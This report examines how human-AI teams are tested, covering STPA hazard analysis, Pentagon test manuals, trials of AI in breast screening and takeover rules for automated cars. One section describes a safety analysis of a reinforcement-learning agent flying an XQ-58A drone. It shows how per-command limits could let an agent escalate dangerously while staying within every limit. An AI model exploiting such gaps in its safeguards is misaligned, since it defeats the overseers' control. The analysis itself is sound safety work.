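STPA links each hazard to the losses it could lead to. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner used it on a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 at a scale of 1 to 8.5. They traced every hazard to at least one of four losses, including loss of the mission or its data. If they couldn't trace a hazard to a loss, either it wasn't a hazard or they had left a loss off the list. They analysed 33 commands and found 73 ways a command could be unsafe. In one, the operator retracts the flaps, which help a wing produce lift at low speed, without realising how slowly the aircraft is flying. The causes they listed included a wrong or missing airspeed on his display. They used causes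 like that to derive training requirements, checklist items and functions to verify by test.

McCafferty and Bumgardner also removed unsafe commands that could occur only after several things had gone wrong. That made the list manageable and let them match each remedy to one command. This shortcut is risky for handoffs, though, because a slow link and a distracted operator may each be harmless alone but unsafe together.

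### An aircraft flown by neural networks

The best-documented use of STPA on a human-AI team before a flight test comes from the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron. In July 2023, machine-learning agents flew an XQ-58A drone. According to Bowers and Thomas, this was the first time such agents had flown a drone in the heaviest of the US military's five classes. Engineers had trained the agents in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents controlled the throttle, the roll rate and how hard the aircraft pulled up. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents.

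The squadron already had several safeguards. Software on the aircraft cut back any command outside set limits, and switched the agent off if the aircraft broke its speed or altitude limits. The agent could also switch itself off, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. Analysts treated the agent as a black box that might do anything at any moment, and examined whether the safeguards could handle it. The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training in the method. The control structure they drew included the software, the remote pilot, an operator for the agent, a test conductor and the pilot of a chase aircraft.

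The analysts found serious problems even after the ordinary airworthiness and safety reviews were complete. The limits applied to each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands. They also did not depend on earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft harder and harder while staying within every limit.

Control could also pass between the agent and the remote pilot in ways that left their roles unclear. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent wasn't always in control in that mode. MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, which includes the original paper's abstract, calls the possible consequences of confusion over who was flying catastrophic. An automatic manoeuvre was supposed to make the handover safe by levelling the aircraft before the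 pilot took control, but it introduced risks that its designers hadn't foreseen.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 autonomy guidebook lists the ambiguous handoff procedures among the findings. According to the guidebook, the team also found 50 other safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

Those are large numbers for an aircraft that had already passed its reviews. They don't show how many of the issues would have caused an accident, and experts may have found some of them simply because they spent extra days thinking about the aircraft, whatever method they used. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook, so he isn't a neutral judge of STPA. McCafferty and Bumgardner, who had no part in developing STPA, likewise concluded that it identified risks they might otherwise have missed. But they found it time-consuming to learn and apply, and poor at pinpointing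 hardware or software failures. The guidebook adds that results vary with the analysts' expertise, and that STPA doesn't itself produce probabilities, so testers can't use it alone to determine which of 50 issues is the most likely.

The analysis found that the squadron couldn't easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft switched the agent off, so the only way to test that safeguard was to fly the aircraft to its real limits. The search drones could have the same problem with their battery reserve. If testers can raise the reserve to 60 per cent for a day, they can watch a drone turn for home with plenty of charge left. Engineers have to build that option into the design, and Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA while the design can still be changed. By the time of their own analysis the design was fixed, and the squadron had to work around some problems by changing its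 procedures.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Norwegian researchers Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied a variant of the method to a team that resembles the coastguard's. The variant, STPA-Coordination, examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. The researchers observed a five-day course in which military operators managed up to three drones, alternating between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. After switching roles, operators sometimes misjudged whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion. Alerts from several drones made them miss cues or respond late.

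In the Norwegian study, the drones' fallbacks worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task. The coastguard's late answer could cause the same kind of uncertainty, and a test that checked only whether the drone climbed on time would miss it. The study's detailed analysis covers one session in February 2024, so it shows that such confusion occurs but not how often.

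### What the Pentagon requires

Two Pentagon manuals, both in force since 9 December 2024, set rules for this work in US defence programmes. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), Manual 5000.100, covers the overall test plan. It names concepts of operations as one source of the technical measures for judging whether a system is effective. It also requires measures of workload, situational awareness and users' trust.

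Manual 5000.100 also extends the chain from the test to the decision it is meant to inform. Planners must draw up an "integrated decision support key", which matches each decision about a programme with the measures it depends on and the data that will supply them. For the coastguard, one decision might be whether to let a single operator supervise four drones. It would depend on the share of requests she answers within 20 seconds, and the data would come from the runs in which all four drones request help. The key would also show if the coastguard was about to make that decision after testing only runs in which one drone requests help.

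The second manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires the test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must establish what the system, including its human, is supposed to do, how it is supposed to do it, and what might prevent it. They must collect data on usability, response time, and how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly or does something unintended. They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to perform.

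Another item is whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For the search drones, testing this requires an event that isn't in the ConOps, such as a drone reporting that it is searching while it circles the same patch of sea. The manual encourages such tests. It lists combinatorial testing, the family of methods that includes pairwise coverage, among its examples of suitable techniques, and defines negative testing as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs. It sets no pass marks for teaming, so a programme must derive them from its own requirements and ConOps.

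The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types, though the department intends to update it when test procedures for those have matured. The manual would therefore cover an image classifier trained on labelled photographs of rafts, but not the agents that flew the XQ-58A or an assistant that used a language model to summarise the drones' finds for the operator. The guidebook on developmental testing does not exclude these types of AI, so it can use the XQ-58A as an example.

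There is no sign that the department has revised the manual since, but the evidence is incomplete because DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* doesn't list the manual itself. The log, with entries up to April 2026, shows no later version of the parent instruction that the manual implements. In February 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, added *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) to the same series, but that manual covers a different subject.

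Manual 5000.101 may be revised, because it draws part of its authority from the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

### What traceability cannot do

The coastguard's testers may link every clause of the ConOps to a test and every test to a clause. These links show that no clause was forgotten, but not that the tests are good or the clauses are right. For example, the run in which the operator is instructed to stay silent is correctly linked to the fallback clause, and would fill that row of the record even if nobody ever tested whether she can answer four drones in time. Similarly, the drones could pass every test of the 20-second limit when 40 seconds would have served survivors better.

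Traceability covers only what someone wrote down. In the search-drone ConOps, the drones work in airspace closed to other aircraft, and the duty officer decides whether to send a rescue crew. If that crew comes by helicopter, it will fly into the closed airspace at low altitude, towards the spot where a drone is circling. No clause covers this case, so testers could link each clause to a test, and the system could pass both tests, without anyone noticing that the clauses conflict.

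STPA has a better chance of catching the conflict, because "a drone hits another aircraft" is an obvious item for its list of losses. But someone still has to include the helicopter in the control structure. While drawing theirs, McCafferty and Bumgardner's team discovered that many of their assumptions about the aircraft were wrong, and the design engineers had to correct them. Bowers and Thomas advise inviting operators and system experts as well as the test team. The coastguard should also invite a rescue pilot, who would probably ask where the drones go when the helicopter arrives.

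## How does the AI's role decide what it is compared with?

A pass mark lets the coastguard check whether one operator and four drones meet its requirement. To find out whether they do better than another arrangement, it also needs a baseline. If testers compare the new team with the current arrangement, in which one pilot flies one drone by hand, some of the improvement will come from having four aircraft instead of one, whatever the AI contributes. If they compare it with four pilots flying four drones, both teams have the same number of aircraft, but the new team could find slightly fewer rafts and still be worth having because it needs one operator instead of four. The right baseline depends on what the coastguard has to decide and on the job the ConOps gives the AI.

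### Person alone, AI alone

Arguments about human-AI teams usually depend on how the team's performance compares with that of the person working alone and that of the AI working alone. A team can do better than one and worse than the other.

Suppose a radiologist reading scans by herself is right 80 per cent of the time, a program is right 88 per cent of the time, and the radiologist using the program is right 85 per cent of the time. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program for its radiologist needs to compare the team with the radiologist alone, and can expect five more correct answers per hundred scans. A hospital deciding whether a radiologist should read these scans at all needs to compare the team with the program alone, and can expect three fewer correct answers per hundred if she is involved.

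Now suppose the law forbids a diagnosis without a radiologist. The hospital can't choose the AI alone, so the three-point loss is no reason to reject the team, and the relevant comparison is with the hospital's current practice. The AI's own score still helps to show how much performance is lost because of the rule, which lawmakers may want to know. It also suggests that the radiologist and the AI could work together better than they do.

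How much better the team could do depends on which scans each of them gets wrong. Suppose that out of 100 scans both are right on 70, only the program is right on 18, only the radiologist is right on 10, and both are wrong on 2. If the radiologist keeps every answer on which they agree, only the 28 disagreements are left to settle. Tossing a coin would settle 14 of them correctly on average and bring the team to 84, one below its actual score of 85. Always adopting the program's answer would give 88, and always picking the right one would give 98. The team therefore needs hardly any judgement about when to trust the program to beat the radiologist's own score of 80 by five points, even though that gain looks like successful teamwork.

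### One image, several jobs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts radiology software by function, and the type of software largely determines what the maker has to test.

| Type | Software's job | Main comparison | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | Review with and without the alerts | Time until a clinician reviews the image; accuracy of the algorithm |
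| Detection aid | Helps a radiologist to find abnormalities | Readers with and without the software | Readers' performance; the software's performance alone |
| Diagnosis aid | Describes how suspicious a lesion looks | Readers with and without the software | Sensitivity and specificity, for readers and for the software alone |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Does both | As for the two aids | Measures from both aids |

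Triage software works like the coastguard's classifier when it only sorts the queue. Under the regulation, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, such software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual care remains the default for every case. The FDA adds that the software may pass on only the triage and notification from its analysis. As with the rafts, the natural measure is time. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, a copy of the rule, gives faster review by named clinicians as an example of the effectiveness a maker must demonstrate. The maker must also report the algorithm's accuracy, with separate results for factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

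Under the regulation for detection aids, as reproduced by FindLaw, the software is not meant to replace review by a qualified radiologist. The maker has to assess both whether the software improves readers' performance and how well it performs on its own.

Radiologists differ a good deal, which makes such an improvement hard to measure. *From X-Rays to AI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, notes that authorities often expect a "fully crossed" study, in which every reader judges every case. If each reader judges the cases both with and without the software, differences in skill affect both sets of results equally.

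Under the definition in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinician also makes the decisions about the patient when the software is a diagnosis aid. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, which is a consultancy's advice rather than law, lists a reader study and a standalone test for this type. It warns that confirming what each lesion is may require a pathology report or long-term follow-up images. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the guide combines the detection and diagnosis tests. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis* places this combined software in class II, the same regulatory class as diagnosis aids.

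Software that diagnosed on its own would need a different study, because there would be no reader whose performance it could improve. Testers would compare its diagnoses with biopsy results or later illness, and its error rates with those of the clinicians who now do the job.

The American College of Radiology reports that a manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some products of all four types from review before sale, under added conditions. An exemption would change who examines the evidence, but a triage program would still need a different comparison from a detection aid.

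Some uses of mammography software also fit none of these types neatly. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which AI picked out women whose mammograms had been judged normal but who had an increased risk of a missed cancer. They could then have a magnetic resonance scan, which finds more tumours but is too costly to offer to everyone. A suitable baseline is some other way of choosing the same number of women for a scan. Comparing radiologists with and without the AI would be uninformative, because they have already finished their work when it is used.

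### The Swedish screening trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A new arrangement therefore has to compete with a pair of radiologists, and a study that compared AI with only one would not be comparing it with current practice.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used the right comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* calls it the first randomised trial to put AI into a mammography screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for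 screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They aimed to show non-inferiority, defined here as a rate with AI no more than 20 per cent above the rate without it. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is just under the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show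 that AI reduced interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference was roughly 11 cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from these extra cancers, and a smaller part comes from the lower number of interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them would raise sensitivity without helping the women. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were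 small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues likewise found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for those that had not spread from where they started.

The choice of measure also determined how long an answer took. The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women counted cancers found at screening, which came to 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. Counting interval cancers means waiting two years after the last woman is screened, but they are closer to what screening is meant to prevent.

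According to the expert panel, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. That saving depends on the Swedish baseline. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the same workflow would increase the workload, because every examination with a score of 10 would get a second reader.

MASAI compared one complete workflow with double reading. No group of women had their examinations read by a single radiologist without AI or by AI alone, so neither subtraction in the worked example can be made from the trial's results. The results also cannot separate the effect of sorting the examinations from that of helping radiologists to detect cancers. The trial did not test sorting the examinations while hiding the software's findings from radiologists.

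### Other ways to divide the reading

A Spanish trial gave AI more authority. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026), software classified some examinations as low-risk, and nobody read those as part of the AI-supported process. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers also had the same 31,301 women's examinations read in the standard way, by two radiologists working independently, so each woman served as her own comparison.

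Radiologists' workload was 63.6 per cent lower with AI, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 14.8 per cent higher, and the trial did not show that this rate was non-inferior. A hospital short of radiologists might accept that, but one short of appointments for follow-up tests might not, since the AI arrangement would move work from one department to another.

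Even within the trial, the result varied with the equipment. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but remained stable with digital tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. The operating conditions in a ConOps should therefore include the type of scanner.

This arrangement needs two comparisons. For the examinations that the AI clears on its own, testers have to compare its misses with those of two radiologists. For the others, they have to compare two radiologists with AI support to two without it. An overall detection rate combines both groups, so extra cancers found in the other examinations could mask cancers missed in the cleared ones.

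ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, came closer to covering the possible baselines. The researchers compared standard double reading with one radiologist plus AI, AI alone, and two radiologists plus AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. With two radiologists plus AI, an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. The radiologists worked without AI results, so the researchers could combine the same readings in several ways, but they couldn't test how radiologists would read if they saw the AI's results.

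### Is the AI's own score enough?

Testing an AI on stored mammograms with known outcomes is quick, cheap and repeatable, and the results don't depend on which people take part. But if the AI beats radiologists on such a test, that is not enough reason to use it, as two studies of the same Google program in England's public health service show.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. By itself, the program found 54.1 per cent of the cancers, including ones that came to light only later, while the first human reader found 43.7 per cent. The program's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 per cent compared with the reader's 95.2 per cent. In a simulation where the program replaced the second reader, detection rose by 17.7 per cent and reading time fell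 by 32 per cent.

In British breast screening, though, a further step called arbitration settles the case if the two readers disagree or, at some centres, if either of them wants to recall the woman. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres and asked 22 human readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. One set of cases came from two human readers and the other from the first human reader and the AI.

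| Share of cancers flagged for recall | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after arbitration | Person and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening round | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The full process, including arbitration, found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies used different sets of women, so the comparison is inexact, but this gain is much smaller than the 17.7 per cent in the simulation.

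The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. But they also raised the specificity of the AI arrangement from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent, which spared roughly 3,900 women a needless recall. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had not marked it correctly in 36 of those cases. A standalone score that counts only whether the AI recalled the right woman would still count all 84 recalls as correct.

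The study shows that the program's sensitivity did not predict the result of a workflow in which people could reject its findings. It doesn't prove that the AI should have made the final decision. Warren and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, conclude that better explanations from the software might lead to earlier detection, but they did not test this.

A standalone score also does not show how local rules affect workload. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings for the women included in the analysis, but it increased arbitrations by 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22 per cent at the centre that arbitrates every recall. If one arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, as the researchers assume, total reading time falls by 36 per cent at the first centre and 44 per cent at the second. The program was the same at both centres,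 and the difference comes from their arbitration rules.

The standalone score is still the right evidence when the AI acts alone, as it does for the low-risk examinations in Spain. Nobody can change its answer afterwards, so its error rates are those of the service. But the score has to be measured where the AI will work. When researchers ran the Google program alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the program needed a new threshold for recall.

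Standalone tests can also help check an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, more cancers would get two readers with the newer version. That is a good sign for the update, but how much the second readers would add depends on human performance, which a standalone test doesn't measure.

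The same paper gives a reason why standalone scores may become less useful for choosing between products. It compares programs by AUC, the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer higher than one without. Several programs that had analysed Norwegian screening images had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928. If the programs have reached a plateau, as the paper suggests, a hospital would learn more by testing how its radiologists should work with any of them than by comparing their scores.

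Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research in general should make this shift from beating people to working with them. They would keep standalone tests, which they think answer a different question. For example, a driverless car must be safe by itself, but people share the road with it, monitor fleets and may have to take over, so a complete evaluation has to include those people.

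### When a team beats both partners

A team can outperform both the human and the AI only if the two fail on different cases, as in the example of the 100 scans, and the team has some way to tell whose answer to trust on each case.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews, which are surveys of research evidence, with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either achieved alone. They also cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI can make a worse partner than a less accurate one, because people find its failures harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues chose these examples to support a position, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

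The AI's role can matter as much as its accuracy. In another experiment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people did creative work with a language model. When the model commented on their writing, non-experts came closer to the quality of experts. When the model wrote a draft for people to revise, the experts did worse because they anchored on it. Testing only one of these roles or groups would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

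Changing the AI's role can also be enough to make a team do better or worse than either partner alone. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone filmed each road ahead, and a person or an AI judged whether the road was clear and chose the route. The AI was faster than the person, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. The simulation kept their abilities constant and changed only how they worked together. In one version the person and the AI split the terrain types between them, in another the person had to approve the AI's judgements, and in a third the AI could override the person.

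Not all of these arrangements performed somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone. Their ranking also changed with conditions, and enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same produced large shifts for some arrangements. Testing the person and the AI separately would therefore not have reliably established the upper and lower limits of the team's performance. However, the simulated people followed programmed rules. One rule made them more suspicious after each road was declared clear, and the simulation does not show whether real operators behave that way.

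### Borrowing results from another arrangement

Few organisations can afford to run a trial with 100,000 participants, so most will look for published results. They need to check that the people and the AI in those studies worked together in the way their own ConOps proposes, because the word "team" in a title is poor evidence that they did.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, collected 419 records of research on human-AI teams and related collaboration, and read 86 of the papers in full. From their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 seemed to be direct evidence about people working with AI, but the full texts showed that 36 of those were not. Some were reviews or theory, others examined a mechanism without observing the arrangement in question, and in eight the arrangement could not be determined. Four papers that had seemed marginal were direct evidence.

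The audit found 27 papers about one person with one AI and 23 about several people working together around an AI. Of the 27 one-person papers with usable information on outcomes, 14 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" to describe what they studied. Shi and colleagues contrast two medical experiments. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in teams of four with an AI agent in simulated intensive care. A hospital could use the endoscopy result to predict how a doctor will respond to advice, but not whether a nurse will speak up when the AI is wrong.

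Only 20 of the 86 papers also specified who could see the AI's output. Shi and colleagues had two language models classify the arrangements from the papers' titles and any available abstracts, in four separate runs. Where all four runs agreed on the kind of arrangement, they still differed from the full-text reading in 34 per cent of cases. Test planners should therefore not rely on a summary, even when several summaries agree.

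These counts don't represent the whole field, because the researchers chose 86 papers where they expected confusion. The coding also took judgement, and two of the coders assigned the same arrangement to only 9 of 16 papers before the lead researcher settled the differences. In a way, this supports the audit's point, since even trained readers found it hard to work out who had done what with whom.

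Before pooling results, Shi and colleagues would have reviewers ask who can accept or override the AI's output, what expertise people have, how long they work together, who sees the output, and what is at stake. The screening studies differ on several of these points, and in what they used as a baseline:

| Study | What the AI settles without a radiologist | When people see its findings | Compared with |
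|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | No examination | While reading | Two radiologists |
| Spanish trial | Low-risk examinations | While reading the rest | Two radiologists |
| London study | No examination | At arbitration | Two human readers, then arbitration |
| Stockholm study, with three readers | No examination | Not while reading | Two radiologists |

A hospital might want to copy the Stockholm arrangement but show its radiologists the AI's findings as they read. The AI would then no longer be an independent third reader, because the radiologists might adopt its mistakes or stop looking where it found nothing. The hospital would have to test whether its radiologists still find the cancers that the AI misses.

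## How are handoffs tested?

Time matters much more in tests of handoffs, because a driver whose car is about to stop steering itself may not have the extra minute that a radiologist can usually take over a mammogram when she disagrees with an AI system. Automated driving is a useful main case because regulators have specified how the car must signal the driver to take over, how long it must wait, and what it must do if the driver doesn't respond.

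### Six stages and a time budget

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway while the driver reads her email, and it reaches roadworks it can't handle. The handoff to the driver has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What testers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The car passes the first sign for the roadworks | The time it passes the sign |
| Detection | The software recognises the roadworks | The time the request starts |
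| Alert | A light and a sound reach the driver | Her first glance away from the email |
| Understanding | She works out what is wrong and what to do | Nothing directly, though they can ask her later or check whether her action fits the situation |
| Action | She takes the wheel and brakes | Her first touch and first input |
| Confirmation | The car stops steering and shows that she has control | The time the display changes |

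The handoff succeeds only if there is enough time for all of this:

time available > detection + alert + understanding + action + confirmation

Timing starts when the need for a handoff arises, which can be well before the alert. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and the first sign is 600 m before the roadworks, which leaves 20 seconds. The software takes 6 seconds to recognise the roadworks, the driver takes 1 second to notice the alert, 7 to understand it and 2 to act, and the car takes 1 second to confirm. The handoff takes 17 seconds in total and succeeds with 3 to spare. If low sun delays detection by 4 seconds, the handoff fails, even though the driver is just as quick. A test that timed the handoff from the alert would record 11 seconds in both cases.

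The stages of a handoff can overlap, because a driver may grab the wheel before she understands why. Testers should time the whole handoff as well as each stage. The separate times help testers find the cause of a delay. For example, a louder alarm would not shorten a delay caused by low sun.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the average

Response times usually spread much further on the slow side than on the fast side, so engineers often model them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If handoffs have a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the share that misses a time limit of L seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(L/8)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 33 per cent would miss a limit of 10 seconds, and about 3 per cent would miss the 20-second limit used for the search drones.

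The average in this example is 9.1 seconds. If a report gave only the average, a 10-second limit would seem adequate, even though one handoff in three would take longer.

An alert can have a faster median response time and still lead to more very late responses. Suppose a second alert has a median of 7 seconds but a log standard deviation of 0.8. Operators would again miss the 10-second limit about 33 per cent of the time, but they would miss the 20-second limit about 9 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as with the first alert. The coastguard should choose the first alert for its drones, even though its median response time is slower.

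Testers can also leave out the slowest takeover times by accident. If the system times out after 10 seconds, the slowest people have no takeover time, and an analyst may exclude them. In the first example, the handoffs completed within 10 seconds average only 6.5 seconds. Testers should always report the share of people who ran out of time alongside the average for those who didn't.

To reduce misses to one in a thousand, the first alert would need a time limit of about 37 seconds, and a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre in that time. Designers therefore need a fallback that is safe when the driver is too slow.

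### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without further input from the driver. They may operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In the regulation, the request for the driver to take over is called a "transition demand" and the fallback is called a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

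The demand must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Films and other distractions on the car's own screens must stop at once. Within 4 seconds the demand must become stronger and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. If the driver hasn't taken over, the fallback may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. If there is a severe failure, the fallback may begin immediately.

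In the fallback, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be in its own lane. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the fallback, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

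The car has to keep avoiding obstacles until the driver has control or it has stopped, so the 10 seconds are not a deadline for preventing a crash. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in 10 seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at the normal braking limit, so the demand has to start at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 m is enough.

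The car must also monitor whether the driver is available to take over, using signs such as eye movements, head movements and use of the controls. Unless at least two of these signs have indicated in the past 30 seconds that she is available, the car must treat her as unavailable and warn her. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. A car that used all the time allowed would begin its fallback no sooner than 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of availability. At 130 km/h it would travel almost 2 km in that time, so its ability to keep driving safely matters as much as its warnings.

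Many of these provisions translate readily into tests:

| What testers do | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Have the driver ignore a transition demand | Strengthen the warning within 4 seconds, and start the fallback no earlier than 10 seconds |
| Approach a planned exit with a driver who doesn't respond | Stop before the exit |
| Have the driver unbuckle her seat belt | Issue a transition demand |
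| Have her hold the wheel during a demand while still looking at her phone | Keep control, unless she overrides it with the steering, brake or accelerator |
| Simulate a fault that the system can detect and that stops it meeting the rules | Issue a transition demand immediately |
| Have her try to switch the system back on after a fallback | Stay off until she has restarted the engine |

A trained test driver can do all of this, but none of the listed track tests measures how long a sample of ordinary drivers takes, so the results don't show whether 10 seconds is long enough for them. The regulation requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and mentions testing with real users as one way a manufacturer might validate its system.

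These figures come from the text that took effect in January 2023. The UN's vehicle forum might amend Regulation 157 in June 2026, according to a Council of the EU document, so testers should check the times against the latest version.

### Quick takeovers and good takeovers

A test that measures only time would wrongly rank a driver who takes control after 3 seconds and swerves into the next lane above one who takes 6 seconds, checks her mirror and brakes gently. To judge quality, testers can record how far the car strays from its lane, how hard the driver brakes or steers, how close the car comes to other vehicles, and whether the driver chose a sensible response. They have to keep recording after the car confirms the handoff, because a poor takeover may only show several seconds later.

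Under Regulation 157, when the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the car must also confirm that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. But she could be looking at the road and still not have realised that the car in front is braking.

Zhang and colleagues published the main meta-analysis of takeover times in 2019, before the current version of the regulation. Its combined results from many experiments can help a designer decide which conditions to test. But pooled averages can't justify a 10-second limit, because they don't show how many drivers would miss it or how well the others drove afterwards. Participants may also expect a takeover request, unlike a driver after two uneventful hours on the motorway. Testers can reduce that problem by making the first request unexpected and analysing it separately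 from later ones.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the same UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation 185, isn't yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement that they had six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day.

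*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by Autocrypt, a company that sells vehicle security software, describes two kinds of system under the companion global rules. One needs a "fallback user", a person who takes control on request, and the other is designed to work without one. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe, controlled state.

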